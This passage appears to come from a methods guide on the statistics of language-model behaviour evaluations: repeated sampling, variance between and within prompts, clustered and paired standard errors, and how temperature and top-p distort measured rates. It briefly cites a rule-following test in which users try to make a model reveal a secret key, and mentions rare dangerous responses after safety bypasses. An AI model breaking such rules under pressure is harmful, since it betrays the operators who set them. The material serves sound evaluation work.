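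The at-least-once rate means little without K. A behaviour with a rate of 5% has a 23% chance of appearing at least once in five draws and a 92% chance in fifty. False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a model never shows a behaviour and the judge has a specificity of 0.98, fifty draws have a 64% chance of producing at least one flag, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent. A person should read the flagged responses before the evaluator reports that the behaviour occurred.

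With several prompts, the evaluator has to calculate the at-least-once and every-time rates for each prompt before averaging. Suppose one prompt has a behaviour rate of 0 and another has 0.76. Their mean is again 0.38, but over five draws the average chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 0.50 instead of 0.91, and the average chance of seeing it every time is 0.13 instead of 0.008. Similarly, a rate of 10% in the protocol of Hahm and colleagues could mean that one of the ten messages produced the behaviour all ten times, or that each message produced it once.

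## How many responses should be drawn for each prompt?

An evaluator with a limited budget must choose between drawing more responses per prompt and using more prompts. If a prompt gives the same result every time, a second response to it adds nothing, so the money is better spent on another prompt. If the result varies from draw to draw, repeated draws make the estimate more precise, up to a limit.

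### Two sources of variance

Miller treats the prompts in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger population of prompts that the evaluator could have used. The overall score then depends on chance in two ways. A different sample of prompts might trigger the behaviour more or less often, and the model might respond differently if given the same prompts again.

The score of one response to prompt i is

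score = xᵢ + error

Here xᵢ is the behaviour rate for that prompt, and the error is the difference between xᵢ and the single response's score of 0 or 1. The between-prompt variance is the variance of xᵢ across prompts. The within-prompt variance is the variance of the error, averaged over prompts. For scores of 0 or 1, it equals the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ).

Averaging K independent draws for a prompt divides the variance of the error by K, but it leaves xᵢ as it was. Averaging over n independent prompts then divides both parts by n:

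variance of the mean score = (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / K) / n

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Adding prompts reduces both parts of the variance, while adding draws per prompt reduces only one, so for a fixed total number of responses, drawing one per prompt gives the smallest standard error. Repeated draws only make sense when prompts are scarce or expensive, or when the evaluator wants results for individual prompts.

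Miller's example assumes that the rates xᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-prompt variance is then 1/12 and the within-prompt variance is 1/6.

| Draws per prompt | Variance × n | Cut in variance | Cut in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | | |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 18% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 29% |
| 6 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 33% |
| No limit | 1/12 | 2/3 | 42% |

The second draw reduces the variance more than the third through sixth draws combined. Token probabilities give the result in the bottom row in one pass, because they provide xᵢ directly, with no sampling error to average out. Miller recommends them when they are available and the model answers in its first token without reasoning. He advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variance, since that changes the behaviour under study.

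### These prompts or new ones?

Suppose an evaluator sends 200 descriptions of bad investment plans to a model that endorses 20% of them on average. The between-prompt variance is 0.04 and the within-prompt variance is 0.12. For scores of 0 or 1, the two always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average endorsement rate, which here is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The table gives standard errors in percentage points.

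| Prompts | Draws per prompt | Claim about new prompts | Claim about these prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 200 | No limit | 1.4 | 0 |
| 800 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

With 200 prompts, drawing more responses per prompt cannot bring the standard error for new prompts below 1.4 points. Sending 800 prompts once each brings it below that level.

The last column applies when the evaluator makes no claim beyond the prompts in the test. A developer who runs the same 200 prompts before every release may only want to know whether the score on those prompts has changed. The between-prompt variance then drops out of the formula:

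variance for a fixed set of prompts = within-prompt variance / (n × K)

The two claims need different error bars because a standard error describes how much the result would vary if someone repeated the measurement. To repeat it for these 200 prompts, they would send the same prompts again, so only the draws would change. If the claim is about how the model handles bad investment plans in general, they would have to collect 200 new plans, and the result would also vary because some collections contain more tempting plans than others.

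Most published claims are general, since few readers care about the 200 plans themselves. But the wider error bar is valid only if the prompts resemble a random sample of those the claim is about. If the evaluator wrote all 200, neither standard error accounts for how they differ from the prompts users send.

Scores also depend on the exact wording of a prompt. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) reworded the questions of three benchmarks without changing their meaning and tested five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models' score ranges often overlapped so much that the choice of wording could change which model ranked first. The researchers also estimated how many wordings an evaluator needs to get within one percentage point of the true average at least 90% of the time. The number depended on both the model and the benchmark, so they propose estimating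 it first on a cheap model.

An evaluator who already plans to draw several responses per prompt can use a different wording for each one. The within-prompt variance then includes the effects of both wording and random sampling, and averaging the responses reduces the noise from both.

### Pooling all the responses

For the 800 responses in the second row of the table, the standard error is 1.9 points for new prompts and 1.2 points for the fixed set of prompts. A common mistake is to treat the responses as 800 independent observations and use the formula for a single proportion, which gives √(0.2 × 0.8 / 800), or 1.4 points. This is too small for new prompts because four responses to the same plan provide less information about investment plans than four responses to different plans. It is too large for the fixed set because the formula assumes that every response has the same 20% chance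 of being an endorsement, and so treats lasting differences between prompts as random variation.

For new prompts, pooling makes the standard error too small by a factor of

√(1 + (K − 1) × ρ), where ρ = between-prompt variance / (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance)

Statisticians call ρ the intraclass correlation. In the example it is 0.25, so the factor is 1.3 with four draws and 2.4 with twenty. The pooled error bar becomes more misleading as the evaluator draws more responses per prompt.

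In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both errors. They had 16 models write programs for 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, five times per problem with each of two prompts. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for those 99. With the correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

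*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) gives another example of the second error, in which a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks four times. The pooled formula gives a standard error of 1.75 percentage points, but the variation within tasks gives 1.01. The agent solved the task in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 of 512 in a second, a difference of 1.2 points, which is consistent with the smaller standard error.

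An evaluator can avoid the mistake without special software. For a claim about new prompts, the evaluator averages the K scores for each prompt, then divides the standard deviation of the n averages by √n to get the standard error. The averages already contain both kinds of variance in the right proportion.

### Related prompts

The same problem arises when the prompts come in groups. Suppose the 200 prompts describe 20 investment plans in ten ways each, and the behaviour rate depends only on the plan. The evaluator then has only 20 independent observations. With four draws per prompt, the standard error is 4.6 points, but the formula that treats the prompts as independent gives 1.9.

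Clustered standard errors correct for this. Miller takes them from the social sciences and gives the formula as

clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ), summed over all pairs of different prompts i and j in the same group

Each s is a prompt's average score and s̄ is the overall mean. If prompts in a group tend to score above or below the mean together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If their scores are unrelated, the products cancel out and the standard error stays about the same.

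Miller compared the two formulas on real scores of Anthropic models. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44. On MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in several languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. On RACE-H, another reading test, they differed by only 10%. Researchers often build the prompts for behaviour evaluations from templates or have a language model write variations on a few ideas, so these evaluations are likely to need clustered standard errors too.

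### Comparing two models

Evaluators often want to know whether one model shows a behaviour less often than another. If both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can subtract the two scores prompt by prompt and calculate the standard error of the differences. Miller calls this a paired analysis. Some plans tempt both models and others tempt neither, and the subtraction removes whatever effect the two models share:

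variance of the paired difference = (variance of A's prompt scores + variance of B's prompt scores − 2 × covariance of the two) / n

In Miller's example, the two models' token probabilities have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, and pairing the models' results by question cuts the variance of the difference by a third without requiring more data.

Pairing also changes how much repeated draws are worth. Suppose an updated model answers the same 200 investment prompts, with the same two variances as the old model, and the behaviour rates of the two models have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

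| Draws per prompt | One model | Difference, unpaired | Difference, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

With one draw per prompt, comparing two models on the same prompts hardly reduces the standard error of their difference, because most of the variation comes from the draws. Pairing does remove most of the between-prompt variance, so more draws can reduce most of the variance that remains. Going from 4 to 16 draws per prompt cuts the standard error by about a fifth for one model's rate and by more than a third for the paired difference. An evaluator who plans to compare models should therefore draw more responses per prompt than one who only wants a single model's rate.

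An evaluation has an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level when the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors. With four draws per prompt, the evaluator could reliably detect a change of 5.5 points in the endorsement rate, and with sixteen, a change of 3.5 points. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one draw to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. He also calculates that even with token probabilities, an evaluation needs about 1,000 questions to detect a difference of 3 points.

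A comparison on a small test set can have almost no chance of detecting a difference. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, on 45 difficult tasks. A paired test with one run per harness uses only the tasks on which the two runs disagree. In this study, runs typically disagreed on 14% of tasks, or about six, so a difference would be significant only if the same harness did better on all six. The study concludes that the set is too small to detect any difference with 80% power.

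It also found that rerunning the same setup changed about as many results as switching harnesses did. Excluding two unusually consistent Claude Opus models, 15.6% of tasks changed between passing and failing on a rerun, and 13.3% changed when the harness was different. Anyone comparing single runs task by task would have attributed changes to the harness that also happen on a rerun.

### Small numbers of prompts

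The interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this interval for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but find that it performs very poorly with fewer than a few hundred, usually giving error bars that are too small. They recommend using other frequentist or Bayesian methods instead.

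If an evaluator sends 20 independent prompts once each and the true behaviour rate is 5%, the usual 95% interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time. Most of the misses occur when the sample contains no case of the behaviour, which happens 36% of the time and gives an interval of zero width.

The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, contains the true rate about 92% of the time in the same situation. For one case in 20 responses, the methods give:

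| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Wilson | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Bayesian, with all rates equally likely beforehand | 1.2% to 23.8% |

The first interval includes impossible negative rates and stops well short of the other two at the upper end.

The Wilson formula assumes independent responses, so an evaluator with several draws per prompt can't apply it directly to the total. A hierarchical model can be used instead, because it estimates both the spread between prompts and the randomness of the draws. *Beyond the Singular* (2026) proposes one and shows that several responses per prompt make the benchmark score more accurate. It also uses the share of correct responses to each prompt to find errors in the benchmark. A behaviour evaluation could do the same with refusals. If a model refuses in every draw for a prompt labelled harmless, the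 evaluator should check the label.

### How much repeated draws have gained

Drawing more responses per prompt can remove all of the within-prompt variance but none of the between-prompt variance. It can therefore narrow a confidence interval for a claim about new prompts by a fraction of at most 1 − √ρ. The table compares the two invented examples above with two measurements.

| | ρ | Largest possible narrowing |
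|---|---|---|
| Investment plans (invented) | 0.25 | 50% |
| Miller's evenly spread rates (invented) | 0.33 | 42% |
| *Science Prediction Universe* | 0.66 | 19% |
| Zhou and colleagues, median of 14 models | 0.74 | 14% |

*Science Prediction Universe* (2026), which asks models to submit rankings, ran one configuration, Astra Max, five extra times on each of 29 tasks. With so few tasks, the 95% interval for ρ is wide (0.39 to 0.85), so unlimited repetition could narrow the error bars by anywhere from 8% to 38%.

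In the LeetCode study, the largest possible narrowing ranged from 2% for one model to 23% for another. It was limited because, on average, about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. *Contain, Conform, Compare* found a similar pattern. Its agent failed 83 of the 128 tasks in all eight runs and solved ten in all eight.

These results show that repeated draws add little precision on some tests of ability, but they may be less informative about behaviour. Zhou and colleagues requested a temperature of 0.3, at which responses vary less than at the default of 1. They also warn that a test with more problems of medium difficulty would gain more from repetition. Behaviour may well resemble those problems, with a model endorsing a dubious plan or adding a warning in some responses to a prompt but not in others. None of these studies measured this variation, so an evaluator should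 estimate ρ for the behaviour in question.

Some studies instead report a flip rate, the share of prompts whose result changes between two runs. If a prompt has a behaviour rate of x, two independent draws disagree with probability 2x(1 − x), so the within-prompt variance is half the average flip rate. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the median flip rate across ten pairs of identical runs was 13%, which corresponds to a within-prompt variance of about 0.065. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) ran a set of questions twice on many models, and 221 of 4,116 results (5.4%) changed, which corresponds to a variance of about 0.027. The number of changes ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so one model's flip rate is a poor guide to another's.

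Repeated draws matter most for small, widely used sets of prompts. In *Light-R1*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 maths problems. At the usual temperature for such models, 0.6, the same model's score could differ by more than 3 points between runs when they drew 16 or fewer responses per problem. They therefore drew 64 per problem, as DeepSeek had done, and their scores for four models differed from the published ones by 0.3 to 1.5 points. This comparison between two teams' results does not directly measure how much a score varies at 64 draws.

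The variance formula for a fixed set predicts differences of about this size. With a within-prompt variance of 0.12, as in the investment example, two scores on the same 30 problems would differ by more than 3 points about 18% of the time with 16 draws per problem, and less than 1% of the time with 64. But even with 64 draws, the score is an imprecise estimate of performance on competition maths in general. For a model that scores 72% with the same within-prompt variance, the choice of 30 problems alone contributes a standard error of about 5 points.

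### When a whole run goes wrong

All these formulas assume that draws are independent. That assumption can fail if something affects many responses in the same run, such as an overloaded server, a change to the model or a judge that applies a stricter standard that day.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran LiveMCPBench, a test of how well agents use tools, 23 times with the same configuration. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the 95 tasks were independent, the standard deviation at the mean score of 69.4% would be at most 4.7 points, and that only if every task had the same chance of success. The excess is small enough to be chance, but it could also mean that tasks in the same run tend to succeed or fail together. The benchmark's judge rewrites its list of criteria in each run, so part of the variation comes from the judge.

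An evaluator who sends all K draws in a single batch can't detect such shifts. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* points out that even two runs are not enough, because a bad period during one of them looks the same as a higher flip rate. Spreading the draws over several days and comparing the daily averages is a basic check.

### What published evaluations report

The number of responses drawn per prompt varies widely between studies. Among the behaviour studies covered earlier, Hahm and colleagues drew ten per message, Scherrer and colleagues drew five or ten per wording, and OpenAI drew one per conversation in its replays but used a very large number of conversations. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 review of the statistical methods, concludes that the tools already exist but researchers have adopted them unevenly.

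Single runs remain common on leaderboards. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, reports one run per model. To check how much scores vary between runs, it repeated the full test five times for ten models. The standard deviation of the average score on the 28 main tasks was typically 1.3 points, and 2.8 points for the least stable model. One model had nine passes in its official run but ten or eleven in each of the five repeats. The paper warns against ranking models that differ by only one or two passes.

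Even a study with many draws can have an error bar that is hard to interpret. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) generated 100 attempts per problem for their main models, but only five for other models, for which they gave no error bars. To get error bars for the main models, they picked five of the 100 attempts at random for each problem, averaged the results, repeated this 1,000 times, and took the standard deviation of the averages. The original model scored 39.4 ± 1.8% on their 80 easy problems.

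This 1.8 describes how much the score would vary with only five attempts per problem. It overstates the standard error of the average of all 100 attempts on these 80 problems, which is about 0.4 points, and understates the uncertainty for similar problems in general, because the resampling always used the same 80. The published figures imply a between-prompt variance of about 0.11, and so a standard error of about 3.7 points for new problems. The model scored 54.1% after training, a gain large enough to be clear under any of these estimates, but the choice of estimate would matter for a gain of 3 or 4 points.

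### Choosing the numbers

An evaluator can choose n and K by running a small pilot with at least two draws per prompt, since one draw is not enough to separate the two variances. Zhou and colleagues tested pilots of two or three runs on half of their problems, using them to estimate ρ for the other half. The average error was about 0.10, compared with 0.08 when they used all five runs, so the extra runs improved the estimate only slightly.

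Let p̂ be the observed rate for each prompt in the pilot. The two variances are then

within-prompt variance ≈ average of p̂(1 − p̂) × K / (K − 1)

between-prompt variance ≈ variance of p̂ across prompts − within-prompt variance / K

The factor K / (K − 1) corrects for the tendency of a few draws to understate the spread. The subtraction is needed because the observed rates differ partly by chance. Suppose a pilot sends 50 investment plans four times each, the average of p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.09, and the variance of p̂ is 0.07. The within-prompt variance is 0.09 × 4/3 = 0.12, and the between-prompt variance is 0.07 − 0.12/4 = 0.04. With few prompts, the between-prompt estimate can be negative. The evaluator should then treat it as close to zero and collect more data.

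The best number of draws also depends on costs. If a new prompt costs c and a response, including the judge's work, costs r, a budget pays for n = budget / (c + K × r) prompts. Putting this into the variance formula and finding the K that minimises it gives

best K = √( (within-prompt variance / between-prompt variance) × (c / r) )

Zhou and colleagues use the same rule. Suppose an expert charges $2 to write and check an investment plan, and a judged response costs $0.05. The best K is √(3 × 40), or about 11. With $500 to spend, the options are:

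| Draws per prompt | Prompts | Standard error for new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 243 | 2.6 points |
| 4 | 227 | 1.8 points |
| 11 | 196 | 1.6 points |
| 30 | 142 | 1.8 points |

K only needs to be near its best value. Anything from 4 to 30 draws per prompt gives nearly the same precision, so rough estimates of the costs and variances are enough to choose it.

If prompts cost nothing, the formula gives a K of zero, which in practice means one draw per prompt. A company that can take prompts from millions of real conversations is in this position. If the evaluator has to use an existing set of prompts, Miller advises raising K until the within-prompt variance divided by K is much smaller than the between-prompt variance. In the example, 12 draws bring this quotient down to 0.01, a quarter of the between-prompt variance, and unlimited further draws would narrow the interval by only about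 11%.

To compare two models, the pilot should include both, and the between-prompt variance in the formula becomes the variance across prompts of the difference between their rates. For the two versions of the investment model, that variance is 0.016, and the within-prompt variances of the two models add up to 0.24, which is 15 times as large. If one judged response from each model costs $0.10 in total, the best K is √(15 × 20), or about 17.

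The pilot responses can count towards the final estimate if the evaluator used them only to choose n and K. If the evaluator tries several system prompts in the pilot and keeps the one with the lowest rate of bad advice, part of that low rate is luck, and the final estimate needs new test prompts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse. They searched for good prompts for eleven open-weight models on exam questions in maths and law. When they generated candidate prompts by random search and reported the best score on the evaluation questions, the maths results were on average 3.1 points above their reference value, though part of this gap may arise because the two figures measure different things. Drawing more responses to the same questions would not remove the part caused by using those questions to pick the best prompt.

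## Can temperature zero replace repeated draws?

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next token, so in principle it gives the same response to a prompt every time. An evaluator could then send each prompt once, because there would be no within-prompt variance to average out. But this only measures behavior at temperature zero, which may be quite different from what users see when responses are randomly sampled.

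### One path instead of many

In the investment example, the behaviour rate is 38%, but at temperature zero every response begins with "It" and the measured rate is either 0% or 100%.

Only 20% of the responses that begin with "It" endorse the plan, but greedy decoding can still produce an endorsement every time, because it picks the most likely next token rather than the most likely verdict. Suppose that after "It", the word "looks" has a probability of 0.20 and always leads to an endorsement. Eight other words, such as "depends" and "could", each have a probability of 0.10 and always lead to a warning. Warnings have a total probability of 0.80, but "looks" is the most likely single word, so the model always endorses the plan.

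The table shows what happens between temperatures 1 and 0, if the responses that begin with "Yes" and "No" keep their percentages.

| Temperature | Probability of "It" | Probability of "looks" after "It" | Behaviour rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Each row gives a behaviour rate that is correct for its own temperature. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to remove noise therefore also changes what they measure.

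### Miller's two examples

Two examples from Miller show that the same thing can happen across a whole set of prompts. In both, the model answers true/false questions with a single token, and a correct answer scores 1.

In one example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model answers correctly whenever that probability is above 0.5, so half the questions score 1 and half score 0. The average stays at 1/2, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

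A single random draw per question at temperature 1 also has a total variance of 1/4, so temperature zero is no more precise than one ordinary draw. Temperature zero also prevents further draws from improving the estimate, because they would only repeat the same answers.

In the other example, the probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, with an average of 2/3. Three quarters of that range lies above 0.5, so the average score at temperature zero rises to 3/4. The between-prompt variance grows about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. With 200 questions, the 95% interval at temperature zero would run from about 0.69 to 0.81, which excludes the true average of 2/3 at temperature 1. Adding questions would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

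For one-token answers like these, temperature zero rounds each probability to 0 or 1, which exaggerates common behaviours and hides uncommon ones. Safety tests often look for behaviours that appear in a minority of responses, so the rounding would tend to make the model look safer than it is. With longer responses, the error can go in either direction, as with the word "looks" in the investment example.

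### Why temperature zero is not fully repeatable

Temperature zero removes the random choice of token, but the tokens' scores can still differ slightly between runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Many language models use a number format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, and each token's score depends on a very large number of additions.

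These differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" has 0.499, a tiny rounding difference can make the model pick "butter" instead. Each later token depends on the text before it, so the rest of the response may change too.

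The order of the additions can depend on factors other than the prompt. To save time, a provider's server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the graphics processor (GPU) divides up the sums, so a response can depend on how busy the server is. Changing the type or number of GPUs can also change the response.

In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect of batching. It ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, *GYROval*, 2026). With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that this software makes matrix multiplication, the main calculation in a language model,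 about 20% slower. The software also doesn't make results match across different types of GPU.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran greedy decoding with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In BF16, accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths problems varied by up to 9% between combinations, and response length varied by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models' responses diverged on almost every problem within about the first 100 tokens. Results were much more repeatable in FP32, a format with about seven significant digits, and Yuan and colleagues recommend it to researchers who use greedy decoding.

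Long responses are more likely to differ between runs because they give near-ties more chances to occur. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, two runs would differ about 1% of the time for a 10-token answer and about 63% of the time for a 1,000-token answer.

### How much hosted models vary

Evaluators who use a commercial service can't control the hardware or the batches. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) measured the resulting variation in five models. Each model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times, at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. On some sets, accuracy differed by 5% to 15% between the best and worst of the ten runs.

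The table shows their results for 100 questions on college mathematics, with five worked examples in the prompt. Every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo was least stable on this set.

| Model | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs | Correct at least once | Correct every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89% | 76% | 39% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0% | 88% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 0% | 50% | 4% |
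| Llama 3 70B | 25% | 0% | 85% | 22% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7% | 0% | 75% | 3% |

GPT-4o never wrote exactly the same text in all ten runs, but for half the questions it gave the same answer every time. On an easier set, which asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, it gave the same answer every time for 99.6% of the questions, although the text was identical for only 46%. Similarly, when an evaluator counts behaviours, many changes of wording don't affect the label.

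Atil and colleagues also found that longer responses were less stable. When they ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without the techniques that providers use to speed up their services, they got the same results every time. They suspect those techniques cause much of the variation, but couldn't check this for models that other companies host.

Newer models that only have to choose between two options are more consistent. Didenko and colleagues ran twenty models at least 30 times per question at temperature zero. Individual models gave consistent answers in 91.7% to 100% of runs, with a median of about 99.5%. The repeats therefore added little statistical information. The typical model's thousands of responses were equivalent to about 227 independent ones, roughly one for each of the 225 questions.

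The variation that remains at temperature zero can't replace random sampling either. Rounding may change the order of two nearly tied tokens, but it won't move "Yes", with a probability of 0.30, ahead of "It", with a probability of 0.50. If an evaluator repeats the investment prompt at temperature zero, the wording may vary, but no response will begin with "Yes". The share of endorsements in these responses would not estimate the 38% rate.

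### What top-p removes

Top-p sampling keeps some randomness but can make a behaviour impossible. Suppose that, in response to a dangerous request, a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to the token that begins a refusal and 0.03 to the token that begins a set of instructions. With top-p set to 0.95, the refusal token alone reaches the threshold, so the software discards the other one. The rate of dangerous instructions falls from 3% to zero, and no number of draws will reveal them.

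Lowering the temperature to 0.5 has a milder effect, and the instructions would still begin in about one in a thousand responses. An evaluator who draws enough responses could find them, but the measured rate would be about one-thirtieth of the rate in a product that runs at temperature 1.

Top-p applies to every token, so an unlikely word in the middle can also exclude a response. The setting doesn't always make a model look safer. In the investment example, a top-p of 0.75 removed the responses that began with "No" and raised the endorsement rate.

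Published evaluations often use settings like these. Hahm and colleagues, for example, lowered the temperature and used top-p sampling in their friendship study, and the same models could give higher or lower rates without those settings.

### Does the setting change results in practice?

The best recent evidence that temperature makes little difference comes from *GYROval*, a test of cultural values. It describes short situations and asks the model to choose between two reasonable courses of action. Its two scales measure whether the model favours obedience or personal freedom, and sacred or secular values. Didenko and colleagues tested eleven models at temperature zero and at the temperature each vendor recommends, and no model's score changed significantly on either scale.

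The ranking of the models also stayed almost the same, with correlations of 0.966 and 0.989 between the two settings. Two random halves of the runs at a single setting typically had a correlation of 1.000, so temperature seems to have changed the order slightly, but far too little to matter for most uses of a ranking.

This result may not apply to every behaviour. Models that strongly prefer one option will choose it at either temperature, whereas an open-ended response can diverge at many points. The average can also hide changes that cancel out, as in Miller's example, where it stayed at 1/2. The test was fairly small, so it could have missed differences of a few percentage points.

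Studies of exam-style questions support the same conclusion. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found no statistically significant effect of temperature on problem solving. It also cites Song and others (a different group from the one behind *AGENTHABIT*), who found that scores are especially consistent across settings when a benchmark allows only a narrow range of answers.

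In *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?*, Mu, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave models rules such as not revealing a secret key, then had a user try to make them break the rules. They ran the base version of Llama 2 7B, which Meta had not trained as a chat model, 32 times on each test case at several temperatures. The average pass rate fell steadily as the temperature rose and was 12.4% lower at 0.9 than at zero.

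At a temperature of 0.9, the model passed 224 cases every time and failed 266 every time. In the other 1,205 cases (71%), it followed the rule in some responses and broke it in others. With a single greedy response, each of those cases would count as either a pass or a fail. Mu and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main results, partly because it gave the best scores. A developer who deploys the model at a higher temperature should expect it to break rules more often than those scores suggest.

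There is less evidence on refusals. In *My Answer is C*, refusals fell at higher temperatures, which suggests that greedy decoding can overstate them. Joshi and colleagues, who argue against deterministic methods in general, claim that these methods systematically underestimate rare dangerous responses, including those that follow successful attempts to bypass a model's safety training. This fits the earlier example of bad medical advice that greedy decoding never produced.

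Temperature therefore seems to matter least when the model strongly favours one of a few fixed answers. It probably matters more when the answers are about equally likely or when the behaviour is uncommon. An evaluator can check this by running some of the prompts at both settings and comparing the rates for each prompt.

### Which settings to use

To measure what users encounter, the evaluator should use the deployed settings. If the developer hasn't published them, the provider's defaults are usually the best substitute.

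Desai and colleagues set the temperature to 1 for all 53 models in their study of 56 benchmarks, which included tests of refusals, bias and unsafe behaviour. They said they did this because of the earlier findings on temperature and because several of the models, including OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 reasoning models, accept only that value.

Using one temperature for every model makes the procedure uniform, but it doesn't always match what users get. Researchers often run open-weight reasoning models at 0.6, for example. *GYROval* instead used each vendor's recommended temperature for its second set of runs. That is better for comparing products, while a common temperature of 1 compares the models' unaltered probabilities. If many operators run an open-weight model at different temperatures, the evaluator can report the rate at two or three common ones.

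The evaluator also has to be careful about redrawing responses that are hard to score. When too many responses to short-answer questions were unusable, Desai and colleagues collected new ones, including replacements for responses that began "As an AI system...". This makes sense for finding out which answer a model tends to give. In a count of what users receive, it would replace some refusals with answers, and the model would appear to refuse less often than it does.

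Other researchers can still check results that come from random sampling. The evaluator can publish the responses along with the temperature, top-p, model version and dates. An evaluator who runs the model on their own hardware can also record the random seed and repeat the same draws, with the same limits on numerical precision as greedy decoding. Researchers who draw new responses won't get the same text, but their behaviour rate should agree with the original within the error bars. Joshi and colleagues call this distributional reproducibility, as distinct from bitwise determinism, in which every run produces exactly the same output.

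### When greedy decoding is the right choice

Greedy decoding is appropriate if the product uses it. For example, a company might run an open-weight model at temperature zero to extract dates from contracts. Repeated draws then add very little, so the evaluation budget is better spent on more prompts. A few repeated calls are still worthwhile because they show how much the service's responses to the same prompt vary.

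Miller makes a similar exception for research into how a model behaves at a particular temperature. A study of how temperature affects rule-following has to include temperature zero as a condition.

Greedy decoding is also useful for debugging. If responses change after a developer changes the software that formats prompts, random sampling makes it hard to tell whether the new software is responsible. The cause is much easier to trace with greedy decoding on fixed hardware and a fixed batch size. Greedy decoding also helps a developer test a fix for an attack that gets a model to break its rules, because testing is easier if the attack works every time. But a fix that stops the bad behaviour under greedy decoding may only make it less likely under random sampling, so the developer should also test the fix with random draws at the deployed settings.

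Evaluators often run the judge at temperature zero as well, even when they sample the tested model at random. Desai and colleagues did this with every judge model in their study. They did not want to measure variation in the judge's labels, and stable labels make the scores easier to check. But a stable label can still be wrong. If a judge would label a borderline response as an endorsement 55% of the time, at temperature zero it gives that label on every run, which hides the uncertainty.

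## What if the behaviour is too rare to appear in the sample?

A small sample of responses may contain no case of a rare behaviour. If the behaviour occurs in 1 of 1,000 responses, a sample of 100 responses will miss it about 90% of the time. With token probabilities, an evaluator can compute the probability of a text even if the model almost never writes it.

### What a count of zero means

If no response shows the behaviour, the estimated rate is zero, and so is the usual standard error. A more useful figure is the 95% upper bound, the rate at which K draws would contain no case only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ᴷ = 0.05 gives

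upper bound ≈ 3 / K

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 draws without a case, the true rate could still be 3%, and after 1,000 draws, 0.3%.

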